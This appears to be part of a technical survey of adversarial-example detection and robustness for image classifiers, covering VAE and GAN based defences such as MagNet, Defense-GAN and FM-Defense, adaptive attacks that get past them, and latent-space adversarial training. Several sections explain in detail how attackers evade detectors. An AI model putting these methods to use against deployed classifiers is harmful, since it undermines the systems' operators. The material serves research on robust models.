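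### A cluster for each class

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, point out that a later attack defeated Defense-GAN. Their own method checks both the code and the reconstruction. It uses a VAE whose encoder $E$ is also the classifier. Each class $y$ has a fixed centre $m_y$ in latent space, and training reduces

$$\|x - G(E(x)+\epsilon)\|^2 + \alpha\,\|E(x) - m_y\|^2,$$

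where $\epsilon$ is random noise of fixed size and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pulls each image's code towards the centre of its class. For MNIST, the code has ten numbers, and the centre for each digit has a 1 in that digit's place and zeros elsewhere.

A new input gets the label of the nearest centre, but the method rejects it if either of two values is too high:

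- the Mahalanobis distance from the code to that centre
- the reconstruction error

Ghosh and colleagues limit a code's distance from its cluster centre using the equivalent of the three-sigma rule, which would accept about 99.7 per cent of codes from a normal distribution. If codes in an MNIST cluster vary as much as the training noise, which has a variance of 1/3,000, the test accepts only codes within 0.095 of a centre. The centres are 1.41 apart, so the test would reject codes from almost all of the latent space.

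An attacker who wants a 7 classified as a 1 must therefore move its code into the cluster of 1s. The decoder then draws a 1, but the input still looks like a 7, so the reconstruction error should be high. The error is smaller when the two classes look alike. The crude 7 and 1 from earlier differ by an RMSE of only 0.094, while the VAE that Sun and colleagues attacked typically had a reconstruction error of 0.099. For that VAE, a threshold high enough to accept ordinary digits would also accept this swap. Ghosh and colleagues saw a similar effect when they let the size of the encoder's noise vary. The reconstructions became blurrier, which raised the threshold, and the model detected far fewer adversarial examples.

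The cost on clean test images was modest. COIL-100 is a set of photographs of 100 objects.

| Dataset | Accuracy without rejection | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.67% | 97.97% | 0.22% | 1.81% |
| SVHN | 95.06% | 92.80% | 4.58% | 2.62% |
| COIL-100 | 99.89% | 98.40% | 0% | 1.60% |

Most rejections on MNIST were unnecessary, since the model had correctly labelled 170 of the 181 rejected digits. A second step tries to recover rejected inputs by searching from each class centre for the latent code whose decoded image is closest to the input. It labelled 110 of the 181 correctly. For digits altered by a single-step gradient attack, it labelled 97 per cent correctly at a perturbation budget of 0.06 and 87 per cent at 0.30.

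Ghosh and colleagues first tested an attacker who knew the encoder but not the decoder. Single-step attacks of increasing size got at most 3.89 per cent of MNIST images misclassified. Beyond that point, larger steps only led to more rejections. The model rejected every example from stronger stepwise attacks on all three datasets. They then also gave the attacker the decoder and both thresholds, and tried to move 1,000 images from each of MNIST and SVHN into each of the nine other classes. All 18,000 attempts failed.

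That is a more demanding test than the one MagNet passed, but the attack may have been weaker than it needed to be. It minimised a sum of terms for the reconstruction error, the distance to the target centre and the size of the pixel change. Such a search can stop just outside a threshold because going further would require too large a pixel change, which a determined attacker would accept. The printed formula also multiplies by the covariance, where Mahalanobis distance requires its inverse. This is probably a misprint, since an attack implemented that way would hardly pull the latent code towards the target.

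The best evidence for combining the two checks comes from a test in which Ghosh and colleagues altered 100 images of random noise to pass as digits or house numbers. Most got past the encoder's check but had very high reconstruction errors, so the model rejected them. The few it accepted had turned into legitimate images of the target class.

### Changing each factor and watching the prediction

In 2020, Wang and the same five co-authors as on the one-factor attack published a detector called FM-Defense (feature manipulation defence). The idea is that a classifier still labels a clean 7 as a 7 when its strokes get a little thicker, while a perturbation designed for one exact image stops working when that image changes.

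For an input $x$, the detector works as follows:

1. Encode $x$ and choose one latent factor $i$.
2. Draw random changes to that factor, in widening steps, until there are 100 new values within its normal range.
3. Decode the 100 altered codes and classify the images.
4. Record the score $r_i$, the percentage of these images that get the same label as $x$.
5. Repeat for the other chosen factors.

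Each factor has a threshold $\theta_i$, set on clean images. If every score reaches its threshold, the detector accepts the input. Otherwise it adds up the shortfalls,

$$D = \sum_{i:\, r_i < \theta_i} (\theta_i - r_i),$$

and rejects the input if $D$ is above a second limit, or sends it for repair if not. Suppose there are three factors, all with thresholds of 80, and the limit on $D$ is 20. An input with scores of 95, 90 and 88 passes. Scores of 95, 72 and 76 give shortfalls of 8 and 4, so $D = 12$ and the input goes to repair. Scores of 40, 35 and 60 give $D = 105$, and the detector rejects the input.

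The team used 20 factors for MNIST, which required decoding and classifying 2,000 images for every input. They used ten factors for Fashion-MNIST and a single feature map for CelebA. They tested 5,000 clean and 5,000 adversarial images from each dataset, using the single-step, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks. They report these rates when all factors share one threshold.

| Dataset and threshold | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged |
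|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5% | over 75% | 19% |
| MNIST, 30% | 85–93% | 25% |
| MNIST, 85% | 99.9% (Carlini–Wagner) | 87% |
| CelebA, 90% | 100% | 0% |

The false-alarm rate behind the abstract's claim of nearly 100 per cent detection therefore varies widely between datasets. The detector raises no false alarms on faces, but it flags seven in eight clean digits on MNIST. The team report similar behaviour on Fashion-MNIST. Separate thresholds for each factor worked better, but the description of them is confusing. In it, false alarms rise with the share of clean images that the thresholds are meant to accept, when they should fall.

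A threshold of 5 per cent still flags 19 per cent of clean digits, which is odd. Each flagged digit must have a factor for which fewer than 5 of the 100 altered images kept the original label. Small changes in thickness or slant shouldn't change the label that often. More likely, the VAE redraws some digits so badly that their labels change before any factor is altered.

This also makes it hard to know why the detector catches attacks. If encoding and decoding a speckled 7 removes the speckle, all 100 images become 7s again and the score is zero, even if the factor is left unchanged. MagNet's comparison of $x$ with $A(x)$ would catch the same example with one pass through the autoencoder. Running the detector without changing the factors would show how much changing them adds, but the team don't report such a test.

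The defence repairs an image by redrawing it from two codes. One holds properties that all classes share, such as stroke thickness. The other holds class-specific details and comes from a second network, which learned to predict labels from clean images. If an attack transfers to that network, the repaired image may show the wrong digit.

With high thresholds on MNIST, the detector flagged 95 to 98 per cent of Carlini–Wagner examples and about 80 per cent of clean digits. When the limit on $D$ admitted only the smallest shortfalls, repair restored the correct label for nearly 90 per cent of the adversarial examples it received and all the clean ones. The team conclude that false alarms matter little because repair fixes them, but a system that redraws most of its inputs relies mainly on the repair step, as Defense-GAN does. Overall accuracy on clean MNIST fell from 99.4 to 98.3 per cent.

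The team put final accuracy at 98.8 to 99.9 per cent across the three attacks on MNIST and CelebA. Their formula adds the share of successful repairs to the inputs the detector sorted correctly, so it is unclear what the result measures. Their comparison with other defences gives MagNet 19.6 per cent against the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, but Meng and Chen reported at least 92 per cent for every version of the attack. Meng and Chen counted flagged examples as successes, which the team may not have done.

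All these results are for an attacker who knows the classifier but doesn't know that the detector or the repair step exists. An attacker who did know could look for a perturbation that survives changes to the factors, so the near-perfect detection rates are weak evidence of how well the detector would work in that case. For attackers who know everything except the parameters, the team suggest choosing at random among many autoencoders, as MagNet does, but they didn't test this.

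### What each test can catch

None of the four papers tested its defence on a one-factor change. Reconstruction error probably misses such a change, because a decoder produced the altered image. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) makes this point about Defense-GAN, which may fail on examples from generative models because those examples contain no separate perturbation to remove. FM-Defense has a better chance. If Wang and colleagues' attack thickens a 7 until the classifier labels it a 1, changing the slant may not change that label, but changing the thickness could restore the correct one. This works only if the 100 new values extend far enough from the attacker's.

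*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) still describes the usual expectation that an autoencoder will reconstruct inputs from another domain differently from its training data. Whether this holds depends on the training data. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) trained one VAE on MNIST and another on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The MNIST model's reconstruction errors clearly separated the two datasets, but the KMNIST model's errors overlapped, perhaps because a decoder that can draw complicated characters can also draw simple digits.

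*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) warns that abnormal inputs can have lower errors than normal ones. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposes compressing the latent space as much as possible, so that it covers the codes of clean inputs and little else.

The entries for pixel noise assume an attacker who ignores the test. Those for one-factor changes are inferences.

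| Test | Invisible pixel noise | One-factor change | Input from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Only if the noise moves the code far enough | Only if the factor leaves its range | Only if the code is unusual |
| Reconstruction error (MagNet) | Mostly flagged or repaired | Probably missed | Often flagged, depending on the training data |
| Nearest generated image (Defense-GAN) | Often repaired, but hard to flag | Probably missed | Flagged if the generator can't imitate it |
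| Class clusters and reconstruction error | Mostly rejected | Unknown | Altered random noise rejected, other datasets untested |
| FM-Defense | Flagged, with many false alarms on MNIST | Possibly flagged if the test changes that factor | Missed if its decoded versions keep its label |

Running several tests together produces more false alarms, just as checking several factors does, so the defender has to loosen each threshold to keep the total false-alarm rate the same.

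## How an attacker stays inside the learned ranges

Most of the detection rates so far come from attackers who ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about a range check has to fool the classifier while keeping every latent factor inside its interval. For an image decoded from a code $z$, that means

$$f(G(z)) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad l_j \le E_j(G(z)) \le u_j \;\text{ for every factor } j,$$

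where $E_j$ is the value that the defender's encoder gives to factor $j$, and $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the limits learned from clean images. The altered 7 must also still look like a 7 to a person, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

This is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the term for an attack built with full knowledge of the finished defence and restricted only by the threat model (the agreed rules about what the attacker may know and change).

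### Errors among normal codes

The limits can stop every attack only if the classifier makes no mistakes inside them. Wang and colleagues attacked a face classifier that was 81.3 per cent accurate, so it misidentified 18.7 per cent of clean photographs. A range check with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent flags only 1 per cent of clean photographs, so at least 17.7 per cent would pass the check and still get the wrong name.

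Their digit classifier was wrong on only 0.9 per cent of clean digits, but a deliberate search can find many more errors. Buzhinsky and colleagues' search did so with faces. *Fortified Networks* (2018) also cites two earlier works that found adversarial examples on the data manifold.

Where such errors exist, the limits hardly complicate the search. After each gradient step, the attacker moves any factor that has passed its limit back to the limit, just as a pixel attack cuts the perturbation back to its budget. A random search can discard codes outside the limits. If the detector computes a more complicated score $s(x)$ and flags values above $\tau$, the attacker can add the penalty $\max(s(x) - \tau, 0)$ to the loss. The penalty is zero for every image that passes the detector, so the attacker then only has to fool the classifier.

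In 2019, Joshi and colleagues attacked gender classifiers by searching over attribute values within a bounded space meant to represent natural inputs. The attack still sharply reduced accuracy. In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu et al. (2020) edit attributes of faces and street scenes, and report that existing defences, including attribute-based ones, fail against their examples.

### A step inside ±3.48

With 20 independent standard normal factors, limits of ±3.48 on each give a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues' one-factor attack on digits moved its factor by 2.23 on average. A step of that size towards the centre can't leave the interval, because a factor that starts inside it ends within 2.23 of the centre. For example, a factor that starts at 3 ends at 0.77, and one that starts at 0.5 overshoots the centre and ends at −1.73.

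Sometimes changing a factor fools the classifier in only one direction, such as towards thicker strokes. A step of 2.23 then keeps the factor inside its interval if it starts below $3.48 - 2.23 = 1.25$, as it does for about 89 per cent of clean digits. For the other 11 per cent, the attacker can try a different factor. Four factors changed the prediction for the 7 that Wang and colleagues illustrate. If each needed a step of 2.23 in a fixed direction, all four would leave their intervals for only about one digit in 8,000.

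The attacker can also split the change between two factors. Suppose the decision boundary is flat, and either thickening or widening a digit by 2.23 would cross it. Thickening and widening the digit by about 1.12 each would also cross it, and both factors would stay inside their intervals for about 98 per cent of clean digits. The latent distance also falls from 2.23 to 1.58.

The check does not protect most digits against shorter steps. The sharpened version of the attack moved its factor by 1.16 on average. For about two thirds of clean codes, the whole latent ball of that radius fits inside the box, so the attacker can move that far in any direction without triggering the check.

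### The defender encodes the image again

These figures assume that the defender recovers the code $z$ that the attacker chose, but the defender receives only the image $G(z)$ and has to encode it. The result, $E(G(z))$, may differ from $z$.

The difference can favour the attacker, because a VAE's encoder pulls its means towards zero. In the earlier example, where the means of clean images have a standard deviation of 0.8, the defender's limits are about ±2.78. If the VAE is also linear and its factors affect separate pixels, decoding a factor's value and encoding the result multiplies the value by 0.64. The attacker can therefore set the factor as high as about 4.35 without exceeding the defender's limit.

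In an entangled code, thickening a digit may also change the encoder's value for width and push it out of its learned range. An attacker who has the defender's encoder can check for this and follow gradients through the encoder. An attacker who doesn't have it can train a similar encoder and hope that the attack transfers.

This works even if the attacker's factors don't match the defender's. If the axes differ by 45 degrees, a step of 2.23 along one of the attacker's factors shifts two of the defender's factors by 1.58 each. Both values stay within ±3.48 for about 94 per cent of clean digits, compared with 89 per cent when the axes match.

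### The game with one threshold

Wang and colleagues describe the attacker and defender as players in a game who share one parameter, the threshold between normal and abnormal values. Under the limits on latent distance given earlier, they compare three attackers: one who adds random noise to the whole latent code, one who changes whichever single factor works, and one who can change only a particular factor.

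All three attackers generally succeeded less often as the threshold tightened, but the one free to choose the factor did better overall than the one using random noise. The average distances help explain the difference, since a limit of 3 would exclude a typical random-noise example, at 7.01, but allow a typical one-factor example, at 2.23.

Attacks on particular factors all fooled the classifier less often as the similarity requirements tightened, but the size of the drop varied by factor, and different factors worked well at different thresholds. An attacker who knows the defender's threshold can therefore choose a factor that works well there. Steps reused across several digits also succeeded less often under tighter requirements.

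Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack is robust against strong defences, but the game doesn't count false alarms, which are what make a range check difficult to run. The defender's best threshold in the game is therefore zero, which blocks every attack and carries no penalty.

Some steps in the experiments were long enough that a range check would always catch them. With limits of ±3.48, any step longer than 6.96 must start or end outside the interval. Wang and colleagues moved factors by as much as 10 in either direction, and the successful one-factor changes were spread fairly evenly over the values they tried.

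Their set-up also mentions a varying limit on mean squared pixel error, to represent defences such as MagNet. The success rates they discuss instead use limits on SSIM, hash difference, latent distance and the share of successful steps. A limit on pixel error would not reproduce MagNet's detector anyway, because the detector has no access to the source image.

### Pixel noise with an ordinary code

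An attacker can also leave the generator out and add noise only in the pixel directions that, as described earlier, hardly affect the code. Let $g$ be the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the 784 pixels, and let $J_E$ be the encoder's Jacobian, with 20 rows and 784 columns. The attacker can remove the part of the gradient that would change the code:

$$g_\perp = g - J_E^\top (J_E J_E^\top)^{-1} J_E\, g.$$

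A small step along $g_\perp$ raises the classifier's loss and leaves all 20 factors almost unchanged. If $g$ is unrelated to the encoder, the subtraction removes on average only $20/784$ of its squared length, which shortens it by about 1.3 per cent. The subtraction probably removes more in practice, because both networks respond to strokes. But the attacker can let the code change as long as it stays inside the box.

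One such published check uses principal component analysis (PCA), a linear encoder. PCA rewrites an image as a list of coefficients, ordered by how much the images in a dataset vary along each one. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial digits had unusually large values in the last coefficients. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced this to the blank border around MNIST digits. Border pixels are almost always zero in clean images, and attacks tend to brighten them slightly.

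The last 74 coefficients therefore vary very little across clean images, and an attack passes the check if it changes only the earlier coefficients. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and on them Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

They also defeated a test of whether a classifier's internal values are normal. This detector, by Feinman and colleagues, takes the values in the last hidden layer and estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class cluster around them. It flags an input whose density is too low. Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it with an added penalty,

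$$\max(-\log \mathrm{density}(x') - m,\; 0),$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{density}$ over the training images. The penalty reaches zero only when the altered image looks at least as normal as half the training set. An attacker can thus aim for the middle of the normal range instead of just inside its edge.

The attack worked on MNIST, although people could begin to notice the changes. It needed only 100 training images at a time to estimate the density, and it worked equally well when the attacker had a separate 5 per cent of the data. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed to catch even attacks that made no attempt to evade it, because 80 per cent of the adversarial examples had a higher density than their source images.

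### Ten detectors and MagNet

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods from seven papers and got past all of them. They distinguish three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector, a limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained it, and a perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. Some of the ten methods failed against the zero-knowledge attacker. One that applied PCA to the classifier's inner layers caught 62 per cent of adversarial digits in its first stage, but also flagged 37 per cent of clean ones.

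For the perfect-knowledge attacker, they combined the classifier and detector into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial", and ran their usual gradient attack on it. Against the detector of Feinman and colleagues, they used the penalty above instead.

*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* describes an attack that gets past MagNet with limited knowledge of the defence. The attacker trains 32 autoencoders and searches for images that all 32 accept and that the classifier still mislabels after each autoencoder repairs them. The attacker's detectors are stricter than MagNet's, flagging 1 per cent of clean images instead of 0.1 per cent, so the images have some margin against the real defence. An attacker without the defender's encoder could attack a range check in the same way, using narrower intervals than the defender is likely to use.

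The table shows how much further the attacker had to move the image in pixels. In each case, the attacker chose the wrong label in advance.

| Detector | Dataset | L2 distance without it | L2 distance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detection network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
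| Density in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| MagNet, limited knowledge | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet, limited knowledge | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The increases on CIFAR-10 are substantial in relative terms but tiny in absolute terms. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 0.45 is an RMSE of about 0.008, or about two of the 255 brightness steps. If a pattern of that size is unrelated to the existing reconstruction error, it raises an error of 0.05 only to 0.051.

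Dropout was the most promising of the ten. It switches off random neurons and checks whether the classifier's answers still agree. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, but they were still imperceptible.

### Searching inside Defense-GAN's generator

An attacker can get past Defense-GAN by submitting an image that its own generator could have made. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, which they revised in 2019, search for a code $z$ that maximises

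$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f\left(G(z) + \sigma\, \frac{t}{\|t\|_2}\right), y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051,$$

where $t$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. The noise makes the example survive small errors in the defence's own search. As printed, the constraint allows an L2 distance of 4.0, or an RMSE of 0.14, which is a visible amount of change on a digit.

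The defence's paper claimed 96 per cent accuracy under attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had reduced this to 55 per cent by using an approximate gradient for the defence's search step. The latent search reduced it to 3 per cent with the same budget and settings, and to 5 per cent with the settings the defence's paper recommends.

Jalal and colleagues also explain why rejecting inputs that are far from the generator's images would not be enough. Suppose the defence accepts an image only if its redrawn version is within $\eta$ of it, and the attacker moves the source by $\epsilon$. By the triangle inequality, the redrawn versions of the source and the altered image can be up to $2\eta + \epsilon$ apart. With $\eta = 1.4$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$ in L2 distance, they can differ by up to 4.3, so redrawing can nearly triple the change. Carlini and Wagner saw an increase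 with APE-GAN, a similar repair method, whose repaired images were on average further from the sources than the adversarial images were.

Jalal and colleagues did not limit individual latent factors. Because their search already runs over latent codes, adding limits would only require clipping the codes to the allowed ranges after each update.

### How detection compares with classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that flagging a bad input is as hard as labelling it correctly, if one ignores computing time and a factor of two in distance.

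Suppose a detector is robust on an image $x$ up to distance $\epsilon$. It labels $x$ correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels everything within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr builds a classifier from it that never rejects anything:

1. Given an input within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, run the detector, and use its label if it accepts.
2. If it rejects, search within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for any image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

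The search in step 2 always succeeds, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so the detector labels it correctly. The new classifier is therefore robust up to $\epsilon/2$. In practice, the search is too hard to run.

The theorem is still useful for judging claims about detectors. If a detector has 90 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, the theorem implies that a classifier exists with 90 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier known at the time reached about 79 per cent without extra data. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. Later attacks had completely broken many of them.

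Tramèr doubts that even a very slow classifier could be that good. He argues that nobody knows how to gain robustness from extra computing time, and that the evidence suggests the obstacle is a shortage of data. His construction needs no more data than the detector does.

The proof relies only on the triangle inequality, so it also applies to the latent distance between encoded images. If a range check and its classifier together withstood every latent change of up to 2.23, one could build a classifier that withstood every change of up to about 1.12 without a range check. Twenty pairs of limits learned from clean images seem unlikely to make that possible. But the theorem concerns attackers who will use any change within the distance, so a detector can still catch attackers who don't adapt.

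### What the ranges cost each side

A range check still blocks extreme values, such as strokes far thicker than anyone writes, and it may force the attacker to use a different factor or a larger pixel change. *Attack as Defense* (2021) makes a similar argument for its detector, which relies on adversarial examples being less robust than clean inputs. An attacker can evade that detector by making the classifier more confident in the wrong label, but this requires large distortions, which a second detector could catch. The attack on MagNet shows that this argument has limits, since it passed several detectors and a repair step at once with modest distortion.

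Narrower ranges catch more attacks but also flag more clean images. The table assumes 20 independent standard normal factors and an attacker who moves one of them in a fixed direction, whatever its starting value.

| Limit on each factor | False alarm rate | Steps of 2.23 that leave the interval | Steps of 1.16 that leave the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3.48 | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| ±3.02 | 5% | 22% | 3% |
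| ±2.58 | 18% | 36% | 8% |
| ±2.23 | 41% | 50% | 14% |

The defender has to flag two in five clean images to put even half of the longer steps out of range. An attacker who can move towards the centre avoids the check at all four settings.

### What an honest evaluation reports

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of adversarial examples caught at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, because a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. They also recommend testing with strong attacks and on datasets besides MNIST. The detection network on inner layers caught 99 per cent of examples from simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81 per cent of examples and flagged 28 per cent of clean images, even though the attack did not try to evade it.

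The evaluation also needs an attacker who knows the defence, and an attack may fail only because it was badly designed. The dropout detector still caught 60 per cent of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They then changed the loss so that the image had to fool many fixed copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and the new attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

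Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found the same problem on a larger scale in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They got past 13 defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running several attacks and counting the best one for each image. If one attack fools the classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each alone leaves 50 per cent accuracy, but an attacker who tries both reduces accuracy to zero.

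For a range check, the evaluator should set the limits using held-out clean images and re-encode every altered image before checking it. People should confirm that the altered images still show the original class. Running the same attack with and without the limits would show how much the ranges reduce its success and how much further the attacker has to move the image. Without the unrestricted run, a low success rate could just mean that the attack was weak.

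## Training a classifier to withstand bounded latent changes

A range check can't help when the classifier misclassifies images with normal codes. The defender can instead find those errors and train on them, without rejecting any inputs. This approach takes a region of latent space around each source, usually a ball, and trains the classifier to correctly label every image decoded from that region.

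Stutz and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_w \sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} \mathcal{L}\big(f(G(z_n + \zeta);\, w),\; y_n\big),$$

where $w$ stands for the classifier's weights, $z_n$ is the code of the $n$th training image, $y_n$ is its label and $\zeta$ is the change to the code. The inner maximum finds the change within the budget $\eta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to bring that loss down.

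They set $\eta = 0.3$ and use the L-infinity norm, so the region is a box in which each of the ten factors can move by up to 0.3. Its corners are $0.3\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ from the source in L2 distance, while two unrelated codes of ten standard normal numbers are about 4.5 apart.

### One training step

A single update of the weights works like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their codes, and leave half of the images unaltered.
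2. For each of the others, start with a random change within the budget and take 40 gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss. After each step, cut any factor's change back to 0.3 and keep the code itself between −2 and 2.
3. Decode the altered codes into images.
4. Compute the loss on both halves using the original labels, and update the classifier's weights. The generator stays fixed.
5. Move on to the next batch and search again, because the updated classifier has different weak points.

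Suppose a 7 has a stroke thickness of 1.5, and the classifier gives the right label a probability of 95 per cent. The loss is only 0.05, so ordinary training would barely change the weights. If the probability falls to 40 per cent at a thickness of 1.8, the loss rises to 0.92. The search finds this thicker 7, and the update then raises the probability that the classifier gives to "7" for that image. The search adds computing time, since every altered image needs 40 forward and backward passes through both networks.

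### Fewer errors on ordinary images

Stutz and colleagues argue that an adversarial example on the data manifold is an ordinary test error, because an image like it could turn up in the data. Training against such examples should therefore lower the test error. They checked this on training sets of 250 to 40,000 images, training five classifiers for each size.

On the researchers' dataset of letters in different fonts, for which they had the true generator, latent training lowered the test error significantly, especially when there were few training images. A learned generator preserved most of that benefit. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, whose images are harder to generate. They then replaced the learned generator with a transformation that shifts, shears, scales and rotates the image, controlled by six numbers. Searching over those numbers restored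 the gain on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and worked better than applying the same transformations at random. The search therefore seems useful as long as the altered images are realistic.

Latent training cannot replace training on pixel attacks. Among classifiers trained on latent examples, pixel attacks succeeded about as often against those with lower test error as against the others. Pixel training does make these attacks succeed less often, but it needs roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy on clean images. Combining the two gave better accuracy than pixel training alone, but less robustness to pixel attacks.

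*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds a general theory on a similar distinction between where on the data manifold a small change could alter the outcome and whether a particular attack can make that change in the full input space.

### Learning the allowed changes from pairs

A generator trained on single images has no information about which changes a classifier should ignore. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) provide this information through pairs of images, each containing an original $x$ and an altered version $\tilde{x}$, such as the same photograph in fog.

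They train a conditional VAE on these pairs. Its encoder sees both images, and its decoder $g$ receives the original along with the code. The code therefore only has to describe the alteration, and Wong and Kolter say that this avoids the usual VAE blur. Another network sees only the original and predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for the codes of its likely alterations. The learned perturbation set is

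$$S(x) = \big\{\, g(u \cdot \sigma(x) + \mu(x),\; x) \;:\; \|u\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\big\}.$$

The set must have two properties. The *necessary subset* property means that the set contains a close approximation of each real altered image. *Sufficient likelihood* means that real altered images have a high probability when the code is drawn at random from the ball. An attacker's worst-case search needs the first property, while random data augmentation needs the second.

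Wong and Kolter prove that training a conditional VAE well enough gives both. For the first, let $r$ be the radius of a ball that holds a share $1-\alpha$ of a standard normal distribution. If every code in such a ball around the encoder's mean had a squared error above $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the average reconstruction error, those codes alone would push the average above its actual value. At least one code in the ball must therefore do better. Measuring from $\mu(x)$ instead of the encoder's mean enlarges the radius to

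$$\epsilon = Br + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i},$$

where $K_i$ is twice the bound on factor $i$'s KL term, and $B$ is at least 1 and shrinks towards 1 as the KL terms fall. This radius is too large to be of much practical use. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, they report an average KL term of 69.3, which makes the square root alone about 11.8. The largest radius in their main tests on those images was 10.2.

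Neither property limits what else the set contains. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error function with a single narrow spike of height $a$ and an average of at most $1/a$. With $a = 100$, the average error is at most 0.01, yet one code has an error of 100. Good training results therefore don't guarantee that every code inside the ball decodes to something related to the source.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption, plus three kinds they kept out of training. The last three columns give accuracy under a latent attack within the stated radius, using the same learned set. All figures are percentages.

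| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Unseen corruptions | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Corrupted images themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random draws from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
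| Pixel attacks, L2 | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
| Pixel attacks, L-infinity | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

The paper's text compares 66 per cent for worst-case training at radius 3.9 with 17.8 per cent for training on the corrupted images. The 17.8 per cent figure is for radius 10.2, so the 66 per cent should be compared with 37.2 per cent instead.

On real images, random draws do about as well as the worst-case search, differing by at most 0.3 points on clean, corrupted and unseen corrupted images. The search has a clear advantage only under latent attacks, which use the same generator that supplied its training examples. So most of the improvement on real corruptions comes from the learned set rather than the search.

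Wong and Kolter's other main test used about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and a network that labels the material in each part of the picture. At radius 17, worst-case training gave 35.4 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 27.1 per cent for training directly on the photographs. But on real changes in lighting, worst-case training gave lower accuracy, at 41.7 per cent compared with 45.2.

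### Mixing StyleGAN codes

If some latent factors don't affect the label, the defender can let them vary freely and hold the rest fixed. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) does this with StyleGAN, whose intermediate code has separate parts for coarse and fine detail. For faces, the coarse part affects properties such as pose, and the fine part mainly affects colour.

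AdvMix first finds a latent code for every training image. During training, it keeps the coarse part of the image's code and replaces the fine part with one from a random code. Gradient steps then change each number in the new fine part by at most 0.03 to make the classifier fail. If the classifier doesn't fail, the search repeats with another random fine part, up to five in total. The fine part can move as far as any other face's fine part, so the allowed region is not a ball around the original code.

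Gowal and colleagues compared AdvMix with RandMix, which swaps in a random fine part. In one test on MNIST digits coloured red, green or blue, colour was correlated with the digit in the classifier's training data but random in the test data. When the generator was trained on all three colours equally, a linear classifier reached 88.6 per cent accuracy with RandMix and 85.1 per cent with AdvMix. When 99.9 per cent of the generator's training digits were red, accuracy fell to 53.6 per cent with RandMix but was 85.0 per cent with AdvMix. Random draws from that generator rarely produce green or blue digits, whereas AdvMix searches for fine parts that make the classifier err.

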